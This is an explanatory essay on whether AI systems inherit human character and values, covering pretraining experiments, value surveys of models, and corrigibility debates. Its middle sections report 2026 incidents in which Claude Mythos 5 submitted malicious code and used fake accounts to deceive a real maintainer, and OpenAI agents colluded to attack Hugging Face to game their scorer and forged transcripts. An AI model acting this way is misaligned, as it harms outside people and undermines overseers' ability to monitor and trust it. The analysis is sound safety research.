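A model learns early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, so it can also draw on descriptions of machines. Many of these are poor examples to follow, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a private line of reasoning for Claude Opus 4, in which the model mentioned a secret goal it must not reveal, and then let the model name the goal. It wrote "making paperclips". Nothing in Claude's training would have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the standard example in writing about dangerous AI.

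People who warn about AI might therefore be making it worse. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch on different collections of text. One collection was ordinary web text, and another left out most discussion of AI. They added millions of artificial documents to others, about 1% of the text, describing AIs behaving badly or well in high-stakes situations. For some models, they added these documents only at the very end of pretraining. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with one good and one bad option. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

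| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices before post-training | After post-training | After post-training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 31% | 28% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added at the end | 74% | 48% | 43% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Good AIs added at the end | 1% | 14% | 9% |

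Text about good AIs had by far the clearest benefit. It also cut bad choices from 40% to 6% on textbook scenarios for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Post-training removed only a small part of this benefit. A model trained throughout on such text made bad choices 36 percentage points less often than the ordinary model before post-training, and 29 points less often afterwards.

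The evidence that stories about bad AIs do harm is weaker. When the researchers added them throughout, bad choices rose by six points on the main scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones. After post-training, this model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues think that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. Stories added at the end raised bad choices by 29 points at first, but post-training reduced the increase to about 7.

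These models were far smaller than leading ones, and random guessing would produce the bad choice 50% of the time, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect confusion. The most effective documents also described situations very like the test. Old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, helped much less. Good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment. Adding descriptions of AIs behaving well did more than removing stories about AIs behaving badly, so the practical lesson for developers is to add such descriptions.

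### An actor or a neutral simulator

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI does. If it did, developers would only have to give the Assistant a good character. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same view, expresses confidence that personas are an important part of how current assistants behave, but less confidence that they fully explain that behavior or will remain a good explanation of it.

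At one extreme, the network is like an actor with aims of its own. An actor can change a part to serve his own ends, and the network could likewise distort the Assistant's behaviour or drop the role. People who hold this view often draw the network as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. Its aims might be nothing like a human's, in which case the case for indifference could still be right about the network, however kind the Assistant seemed.

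At the other extreme is the view that the network is a neutral simulator, like a computer's operating system. It works out what the Assistant would probably do, and any goals belong to that character rather than to the network.

Between these extremes, a network might learn to switch characters when that earns a reward. Suppose it can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those games. Bob would be telling the truth, so a search for a dishonest character would find nothing, but users would still get a false impression of what the network knows.

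The evidence does not settle the question. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and completed the file. An actor with goals of its own might have done something more purposeful. In another test, they wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a program for poisoning a city's water. The message stopped before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the result that led to the poisoning program 1% of the time. Across many variants of the message, the version without post-training showed no such preference.

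A simple simulator should have treated the coin as fair. The network may have acquired preferences that match the Assistant's, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the network writes. The Assistant also seems to differ somewhat from other characters. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that characters in written stories lack a core of internal features that other speakers in the model have, and that the model generates the Assistant in a more detached way than it generates a role or a story character.

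### Whether more reinforcement learning weakens the inheritance

Reinforcement learning can produce skilled behaviour without any human example. Programs have learned to play chess better than any person by playing against themselves, and they have no human character. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning on language models than they used to. Marks and colleagues accept that this gives a network more opportunity to develop goals outside any persona, especially if the tasks are unlike anything people do, such as running hundreds of factories at once. But if a network can already simulate purposeful people, adapting one of them may be easier than developing a new kind of agency. It seemed to Marks and colleagues that personas explained AI behaviour as well at the end of 2025 as before, although post-training had grown a great deal that year.

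The best measurement so far suggests that post-training makes models somewhat less human-like. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected the responses of 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments and measured how well models predicted them. Post-trained models nearly always did worse than the pretrained models they came from. In the Qwen family, the gap grew with each generation, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The pretrained models kept getting better at predicting people.

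These differences are small, and they relate to behaviour in experiments, not to concern for others. Reasoning tasks showed one of the largest gaps, and in those tasks people make characteristic mistakes that developers train models to avoid. An AI can stop making those mistakes and remain kind. Persona selection would also predict some decline, since a network that has settled on one well-informed, careful character should be worse at guessing what ordinary people will do. Models trained for reasoning, which usually involves a lot of reinforcement learning, had a slightly larger average gap than those trained to follow instructions (0.14 against 0.11), but Binz and colleagues did not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

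Reinforcement learning can also change which human character a model plays. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises experiments by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat at their training tasks, collecting the reward without doing the work, became misaligned more broadly. Standard safety training made the models behave well in conversation, but they still misbehaved when they worked as agents. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the association between this cheating and being bad. So human ideas about what sort of person cheats were still affecting the models, and in this case made their behaviour worse.

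A superintelligence would have few characters to copy. No human has had its abilities, and most of the superhuman AIs in existing writing are dangerous. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, has suggested that emergent misalignment may become far worse once models think of themselves as superhuman AIs. *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post on LessWrong, also considers it risky to rely on choosing the right character for a superintelligence, because personas do not fully explain AI behaviour even now.

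One commenter on *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* replied that developers can shape a model's values before it becomes powerful, even without good superintelligences in the training data, but worried that developers might reward a character that only pretends to be virtuous. Such a character would never have cared about people, so it could turn on them once it had great power without any change in its values.

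## What the values and conduct of current AIs show

If AI assistants take their characters from human writing, developers could in principle have chosen characters as varied as people are. Surveys of current models suggest that developers mostly choose fairly similar ones. It is harder to establish whether those characters act in line with what they say, and some of the best evidence comes from two incidents in July 2026 in which AI systems attacked real targets.

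### Whether AIs vary as people do

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 language models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey between 2017 and 2022. They sent each model 150,000 queries across 625 scenarios, and scored both people and models on ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including power, security, tradition and benevolence. Each person's scores are represented as a point in a ten-dimensional space, and each model's as a cloud of points because its answers change from one query to the next.

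Most of the clouds lay at or beyond the edge of the region that people occupy. To compare a model with a country, the researchers used a distance that combines the difference in averages with the difference in spread. For bell-shaped distributions on a single scale, the formula is

distance² = (difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, the squares of these differences add up to 1.09, and the averages account for about 92% of that total. Zhang and colleagues found almost the same proportion, 91.9%, for real models on all ten values. Most models were further from the country they most resembled than any two countries were from each other.

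The models' answers also varied little. Of 21 representative models, 11 had a smaller spread than any national group. However, this compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many different people. If a single Norwegian took the survey a thousand times, those answers would presumably vary less than the answers of Norwegians as a group. We would expect this result if each model has one fairly stable character, but it doesn't establish that different models have the same character.

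Differences between models are better evidence for that. Zhang and colleagues sorted people into five types, then found the closest type for each of the 22 representative models listed in their table.

| Type of person | Share of people | Commercial models closest to it | Small open models closest to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
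| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 3 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0 of 12 | 0 of 10 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 9 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

No model was closest to the most common human type. Most of the commercial models were closest to the rarest type, whose members place unusually high value on excitement, power and independence. These counts exaggerate the evidence because the models are not independent of one another. OpenAI made six of the 12 commercial models, and Alibaba made five of the ten small ones. Each model also counts as only one character, however many conversations it runs in.

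Several models don't fit the pattern. Tencent's small Hunyuan models and ByteDance's Doubao were about as close to the human average as people typically are. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly three times as far away. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 gave much more varied answers than the rest. Both had a spread of more than 0.45, while no other listed model exceeded 0.23. So developers can produce models with noticeably different values, although most have not.

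A model's distance from the human average is also weak evidence of its attitude toward people. A model could be far from most people because it values adventure more, which has no obvious bearing on whether it would harm them. Benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) are more relevant. When Zhang and colleagues changed the circumstances in the prompt, for instance by adding pressure from social norms or a superior, these two values hardly changed, whereas power and the pursuit of pleasure changed a great deal. That is mildly encouraging, but the evidence covers only survey answers.

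The results count against the literal version of the argument from human variety, in which AIs' characters would vary as people's do. They fit better with the idea that developers choose characters from that variety, as the persona selection model implies. If most developers choose similar characters, most of their AIs could be decent, or they could share the same fault.

### Professed kindness and actual choices

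Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, tested whether models that describe themselves as altruistic make altruistic choices. He gave 24 models a 15-item questionnaire about their own altruism and 17 dilemmas with two options each. The dilemmas included whether to split $10 equally with someone or keep it all, and whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help. On average, the models rated themselves 5.65 on a scale from 1 to 7, which Andric converts to 77.5%, but they chose the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

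Individual models chose altruistically between 48% (Mistral Nemo) and 85% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) of the time. Grok 4 Fast had one of the largest gaps between self-rating and behavior, rating itself at 89% but choosing altruistically 56% of the time. One small Llama model rated itself too low, at 45%, and chose altruistically 62% of the time.

The average gap of 12 points is hard to interpret, because the two percentages measure different things. A person can mostly agree that she is generous without predicting that she will give away all her money four times out of five. It is fairer to compare the models with each other and see whether those that claimed more altruism also showed more. The correlation was 0.36, but with only 24 models the true figure could plausibly be anything from just below zero to 0.66.

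The choices are an imperfect measure of kindness. Andric asked the models to advise a friend because this made them less evasive, so the models were deciding what someone else should give up. A model that tells a friend not to swim out to a drowning stranger may be worried about the friend. In a pilot study with a third, balanced option, every model chose it every time. Most people would too, and the models differed only when Andric removed that option.

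Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested for the same kindly tendency by giving models the backgrounds of survey respondents, asking the models to answer as those people would, and comparing the results with real answers to 406 questions. The models leaned slightly towards the kinder or more socially approved answer. They gave the more benevolent answer about 53% of the time, when 50% would match people. The lean was largest on questions about avoiding harm and about looking good to others, and absent on questions about softening emotions.

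Post-training seems to be the main cause of this lean toward benevolence. Li and colleagues compared pretrained and post-trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at five sizes, and at four of them the post-trained version was more benevolent. The lean was also strongest when a model answered as itself, weaker when it played a person, and weakest when it predicted what that person would choose, which suggests that the assistant's own character is kinder than the people it describes.

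Li and colleagues then rewrote the backgrounds to describe selfish, antisocial people who tolerated harm. Three models played these parts badly. Their answers about fairness and other people's intentions became less generous, but their answers about helping others and avoiding harm never fell below the human average. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have partly lost the ability to imitate unkind people.

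"Lost" is probably too strong, since a few dozen questionnaire answers were enough to make models manipulative in experiments by Lulla and colleagues, who changed the network itself rather than just the prompt. A correction devised by Li and colleagues also suggests that models can still give less kind answers. It divides the probability of each answer when the model is given a background by a power of the answer's probability with no background. Suppose a model gives the kind answer 70% of the time when playing a gruff man and 80% of the time with no part to play. Dividing by the square root gives 0.7/√0.8 for the kind answer and 0.3/√0.2 for the other. Once these are rescaled to add up to 1, the kind answer is 54% likely. A correction of about this strength brought one model's average answers close to the human ones without any retraining. So current assistants do have a habit of answering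 kindly, but it is shallow enough for others to remove.

A model's view of people could also be worse than its answers suggest. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, tested this with a story about a doctor who finds a colleague billing an insurer for services never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, models credited him with more concern for others, less self-interest and less wish to harm the colleague than human readers did.

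To find out whether the models were holding back a harsher opinion, Wu and Shi compared the ratings of one model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, with its internal activity. They wrote up 70 everyday events, each in four versions that differed only in the person's stated motive, and trained a simple detector for each motive on the network's activity. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when the doctor reported the fraud inside the clinic:

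| Motive | Detected in the network | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 |
| Wish to harm the colleague | 0.10 | −0.02 |

The detectors found hardly any malice that the model left out of its ratings, and the differences in the last two rows are well within the margin of error. The model did exaggerate the virtues. It could also recognise malice when the story gave it reason to. In a similar story about an insurance employee, the model had to explain the motive in its own words. It mentioned a wish to hurt or embarrass colleagues in at most 1% of its answers, compared with 8 to 16% for people. When Wu and Shi gave the employee a grudge, the model's figure rose to between 55% and 93%.

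This experiment tested how a model judges people, not whether the model itself is malicious. But if models exaggerate virtue in the same way when describing themselves, which Wu and Shi did not test, their self-ratings will be too high even without any malicious intent. A better test is what a model does when harming someone would help it finish a job.

### The attack on a software maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally available models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in nine of 43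 runs and affected real people and organisations.

In the worst run of a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attempt failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

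The model had stated in its reasoning that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested whether it would have stopped if it had known that a target was real. They replayed the episode in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code, and added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. When the notes included about four of these, Mythos 5 usually said, when questioned separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16.

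Evidence that a person would suffer had made no difference to the attack rate. But when the researchers added a section to the notes telling the model not to attack, it obeyed in 22 of 25 runs.

That contrast looks like indifference with some respect for rules, but the formula G + w × H allows for another explanation. An AI may disregard a victim because w, its weight on human welfare, is zero. It may also persuade itself that nobody is there to be hurt, in which case H is zero and even a large w has no effect. Mythos 5 often did this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that he or she was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often took the project's file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants.

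Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of intelligence does not explain them. As the task went on, it also said more often that the maintainer was simulated, which the available evidence did not support.

Mythos 5's excuses are some evidence that it cared about something besides the task, since an AI that cared about neither people nor rules would have no use for them. But it may have cared about staying within its permissions rather than about sparing the maintainer, and the effect of the explicit prohibition makes the first explanation more likely. Explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems also appeared in only 11 to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model.

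People can be absorbed in a task too. The seminary students who hurried past a groaning man in Darley and Batson's experiment were probably not indifferent to suffering, and more students stopped when they had time. But those who hurried past only failed to help, whereas Mythos 5 set out to deceive someone. To distinguish absorption from indifference, researchers could ask the model about the maintainer partway through the task and then let it continue. If it stopped after answering, it did care about the maintainer but hadn't been acting on that concern. Järviniemi and colleagues asked their questions separately from the runs that the model continued, so their results don't settle this.

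"Hostile" is a poor description of the attack, which was a means of retrieving the data. Nothing in the investigation suggests that Mythos 5 was trying to make the maintainer suffer. To see how common such behaviour was, the researchers also put eight models through 100 other simulated hacking exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back in other runs |
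|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

When Mythos 5 held back, it did so mostly because an attack looked too difficult, which is how an indifferent agent would behave. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so its restraint is poor evidence of goodwill. Opus 5.5 also never attempted a delivery, and it gave better reasons for not doing so.

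Anthropic investigated similar incidents of its own and found biased reasoning about whether the model was on the real internet. It also found recklessness, which it described as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". Absorption therefore seems to describe Mythos 5's conduct best, though some runs are just as consistent with indifference, and the effect on the maintainer was the same either way.

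### The attack on Hugging Face

The other incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents, which are AIs that carry out long tasks on their own. They were supposed to work in isolation, and some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

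The agents seem to have wanted to know how OpenAI was scoring them. Many already had a way to produce the expected answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find data on Hugging Face that showed how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply once many of the agents' runs had ended and the attack had produced little of use. If the agents had wanted to damage Hugging Face, they would have had no reason to lose interest.

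Wijk and colleagues write that these agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would be useful to the group and were generally inclined to help their "peers". They did not make the same excuses as Mythos 5. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, to get information for the others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for those with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

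An agent that cared only about its own score would not do this, especially if it had already given up on passing. So the agents appear to have given some weight to one another's success and very little to Hugging Face's interests. People also do wrong out of loyalty to a group, and an AI that learned its character from human writing might well do the same. Altruism in an AI therefore does not guarantee friendliness to humans, because it may be directed at other AIs.

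The agents behaved much more alike than 1,200 people probably would have. Of the 533 active on the message board during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. At least one refused, after reasoning that the activity was malicious. The agents ran on only a few models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly persistent unreleased model, so they were more like copies of a few characters than a crowd of different individuals. They may also have been influenced, as people are, by hundreds of others telling them the attack was worthwhile.

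Of the three explanations, absorption again fits best, though here the agents were absorbed in a collective project and understood that it was wrong. In practice, they treated Hugging Face with indifference. An agent that knows an act is unethical and does it anyway must give ethics too little weight to change its decision, even if it gives it some.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on the agents' written reasoning. At least 20% of the agents in their sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts the team checked contained successful small-scale forgeries. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but such tampering could also mislead anyone who judges an AI by its transcripts.

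### How far this evidence reaches

Newer Claude models attacked outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's exercises. They were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from recognising the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). GPT-6 Astra attacked 32% of the time, but it stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed the targets were real.

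UK AISI reported more encouraging results, with a similar warning. In its tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But the institute tried only a limited number of scenarios, and it could not rule out that the models had recognised they were being tested.

Even a perfect test record would not rule out rare failures. If a model attacks in none of 300 independent runs, the usual 95% upper limit on its true attack rate is about 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 10,000 attacks in a million similar tasks. The calculation also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests, and a superintelligence's chance to take control would not resemble them.

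Models that hold back only because of practical obstacles will face fewer of them as they become more capable. In AISI's exercises, the attack rate rose from 8% in Opus 4.8 to 60% in the more capable Mythos 5, and from 0% in GPT-5.5 to 7% in GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% in GPT-6 Astra. The later Claude models broke this pattern, so more capable models don't necessarily behave worse. But a weak model that behaves well may be either friendly or indifferent.

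This ambiguity also affects judgements of overall risk. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its latest model was sometimes willing to misbehave to finish difficult tasks, and rated the overall risk "Very low, but higher than for previous models." It later claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that claim in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

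METR's reason for agreeing will no longer hold if the models become capable enough. METR was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, and after seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Motivated reasoning by the models makes monitoring even harder. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably have missed what Mythos 5 was doing, because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

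## Whether people need AIs with human values, and whether a mixture would protect them

Developers can't yet tell reliably how much weight their models give to human welfare, so it matters how closely an AI's motives have to match human values. On one view, a very powerful AI must share human values almost exactly or the future will be worthless. On another, an AI can want quite strange things as long as it accepts correction and refuses to seize power. Some people hope that many different AIs would keep one another in check, so people would not have to trust any single one.

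### Value fragility

Value fragility is the claim that a future optimized hard for slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless to people. Yudkowsky's best-known example, from the 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, is a mind that has almost every human value but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find the single best experience and replay it forever. Another example is a mind that enjoys feeling that it has helped friends and made discoveries but doesn't care whether it really has.

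Yudkowsky would welcome a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks even that future needs someone in charge who values variety and experience, and that most possible minds wouldn't value them.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not want novelty for its own sake. A mind learns by trying new things, but it needs only a limited amount of exploration. A man who will eat out in the same town for 1,000 nights and cares only about the food could try all 20 restaurants and then spend 980 nights at the best one. Most people would want a change long before the 980 nights were over.

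An AI with slightly wrong values does little harm when its options are limited. The most enjoyable holidays an ordinary family can afford usually offer some novelty too, so an AI that cared only about enjoyment would still choose a good one. But an AI that could rearrange matter however it liked might find something far more enjoyable that had no novelty at all. Researchers call this problem extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

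How much people would lose depends on how the parts of human value combine. Suppose an AI can divide 100 units of resources between enjoyment and novelty, and spends them all on enjoyment.

| How human value combines the two | Best possible result | Result with no novelty | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add them | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Add their square roots | 14.1 | 10 | 71% |
| Multiply them | 2,500 | 0 | 0% |

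Yudkowsky claims, roughly, that several parts of human value multiply. This is plausible for consciousness, since an experience that nobody has is no good to anyone. It is less obvious for novelty. Carlsmith mentions in *An even deeper atheism* that some of his friends would be content with a future of endlessly repeated bliss.

He also cites Katja Grace's objection that Yudkowsky's examples are quite specific kinds of "slightly different". Each removes one value completely. If an AI instead multiplied enjoyment by the square root of novelty, giving novelty too little weight, it would spend about 67 units on enjoyment and 33 on novelty. By the human standard in the last row, the result would be worth 2,222, or 89% of the best possible. On these assumptions, underrating a value isn't disastrous in the way that leaving it out is.

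Yudkowsky no longer relies much on the case of an AI that has every human value except one or two. He has said that current technology is too crude to produce one. He relies instead on the argument from strange drives, which supports the case for indifference.

### An AI that accepts correction

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that strange motives would be fatal in an AI that optimized the whole world and allowed nobody to correct it. He also finds it plausible that current methods produce strange motives, though he notes that models learn human concepts such as honesty and harm early in training, so those concepts could shape their motives. Evolution, by contrast, could not have made people aim directly at spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept of genetic fitness.

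But Carlsmith thinks developers should not try to build an AI that people would trust as a ruler. An AI built this way might take control and refuse to be switched off, even if it had perfect human values, because it would expect people to run the world less well. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and don't resist shutdown or retraining, which safety researchers call corrigible.

Corrigibility depends more on how an AI judges its own actions than on which distant outcomes it prefers. An honest woman may refuse to tell a lie today even if she knows that refusing will lead her to tell five lies next week. She rules out lying and chooses among her remaining options, rather than trying to minimize the number of lies. Carlsmith wants AIs to rule out seizing power in the same way.

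An AI like this could be safe without being friendly. The indifferent AI in the farmland example valued taking the land at 10 and went ahead. If it had first discarded every option that involved seizing property, the farmers would have kept their land even though the AI gave their welfare no weight. But they could not have counted on it for help that nobody had told it to give.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that at least one of an AI's many drives will be open-ended, so it will always have some reason to want more. Carlsmith replies that one ambitious drive needn't determine what the AI does. The AI might dislike the methods needed to take over, fear the consequences of failing, or already be fairly satisfied. These considerations matter little if an AI can take over with almost no effort or risk, as a vastly superior one might. They matter much more for AIs of intermediate ability, which Carlsmith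 hopes to use to work out how to make their successors safe.

Carlsmith compares the problem to image classification. Adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a gorilla can make a classifier label it a school bus, a mistake no human would make. The classifier evidently works in an alien way, yet it labels most ordinary new photographs correctly. Carlsmith thinks rejecting a dangerous action is more like recognising a cat than like designing the most catlike image possible. Recognition only requires a concept that roughly matches the human one, while design would exaggerate any difference between the two. Similarly, two honest people can disagree about unusual cases and both be trustworthy in nearly all others.

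Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, but no comparable argument that a slightly wrong disposition to refuse leads to catastrophe. That is a fair criticism of the case for doom, but it does not establish that refusal is robust. The comparison with classifiers also has a weakness, because a classifier labels whatever picture it is given, while an AI that plans searches for options. If its filter mistakenly approves one dangerous plan in 100,000, the AI will almost certainly reject any single dangerous plan, but if it searches through a million of them, it will find about ten that pass. It may prefer those ten because they serve its other goals so well.

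### Counting good behaviour as well as bad

In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and told a journalist that it loved him. Carlsmith rightly complains that people who worry about AI treat episodes like this as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat the many uneventful conversations since then as evidence that it is easy.

A model that has an alarming incident and a model that doesn't need not be equally strong evidence about how hard alignment is. Suppose that half of new models will have an incident if alignment is hard, but only 10% will if it is easy. One incident then multiplies the odds that alignment is hard by five, while one model without an incident multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Three models without incidents are therefore enough to cancel one incident. A person who counted only incidents would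 become more pessimistic every year, whether alignment was hard or easy.

Good behaviour is weaker evidence that a model is safe if a dangerous model would behave well too. If an honest model would always pass a test and a deceptive one would pass 99% of the time, a pass barely changes the odds that the model is honest.

When Carlsmith wrote in 2025, misbehaving models mostly pursued goals that people could recognise, such as finishing the task. He knew of none that had reasoned that its values were alien to humans and that it should therefore take over. The attacks of July 2026 fit that pattern. Claude Mythos 5 usually stopped when researchers explicitly told it not to attack, as a corrigible AI should. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood that they were going beyond their task and did it anyway, which counts against Carlsmith's proposal because their refusals were too weak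 to prevent the attack.

### Difficulties that Carlsmith concedes

An AI told to achieve a long-term goal without breaking certain rules has a reason to look for ways around them. If it refuses to lie, it may find a way to take power without lying. Suppose its rules have a 95% chance of blocking each route to power, independently of the others. With three routes, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 100 routes, it is 99.4%. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit what AIs can do as well as what they are willing to do.

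The rules also need the right weight. If an AI is only mildly averse to lying, it will lie when the gain is large enough. If it treats any chance of lying as unacceptable, it may say very little, because almost any statement could turn out to be false. Carlsmith doubts that absolute prohibitions would work and expects developers to need a balance, which they could get wrong.

An AI that does well in tests could be scheming to mislead its testers about how it will behave later, which an ordinary image classifier does not do. Carlsmith is very worried about this, and his comparison of AIs with image classifiers applies only to AIs that are not deceiving their testers.

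Even a sincere AI has to keep behaving well in new situations, including its first real chance to seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to face radically new situations constantly, because greater intelligence would give it more options. Carlsmith hopes to make the shift to new situations smaller by raising an AI's abilities while it has no dangerous options, testing it thoroughly at that level, and only then giving it more freedom. Developers would need time to do this, and they might not have enough if they are competing with each other.

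The aim itself also raises ethical questions, as Carlsmith admits, because he is describing a superintelligent servant kept in servitude by its own motives. He thinks relying on strange minds to refuse power might work, but he calls this "extremely dangerous" and wants early AIs to help people find a better method.

### Whether a human with unlimited power would be safe

An AI that reliably follows instructions gives its power to whoever instructs it, so people's safety would depend on that person's character. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, the philosopher William MacAskill compared a wholly obedient AI to a hammer, which can be used to hit a nail or somebody's head. An AI could instead act like a conscientious objector and refuse clearly wrong orders, but not resist shutdown or retraining.

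That person might not be safe either. Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* points out that the argument for value fragility isn't restricted to machines. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness minus suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. In daily life they would mostly give to the same charities. With unlimited power, the first group might fill the galaxies with happiness and the second might prefer a universe with nobody in it. Someone who took the argument to its limit could trust only themselves, and perhaps not even their future self, since a persuasive book could change their values.

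Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would create a much better future than a paperclip maximizer would. But he notes that people who live together peacefully have never shared exactly the same values. They also rely on laws, courts and nobody being strong enough to ignore everyone else. So part of what seems to be a problem with an AI's values is a problem of how much power any one agent should have.

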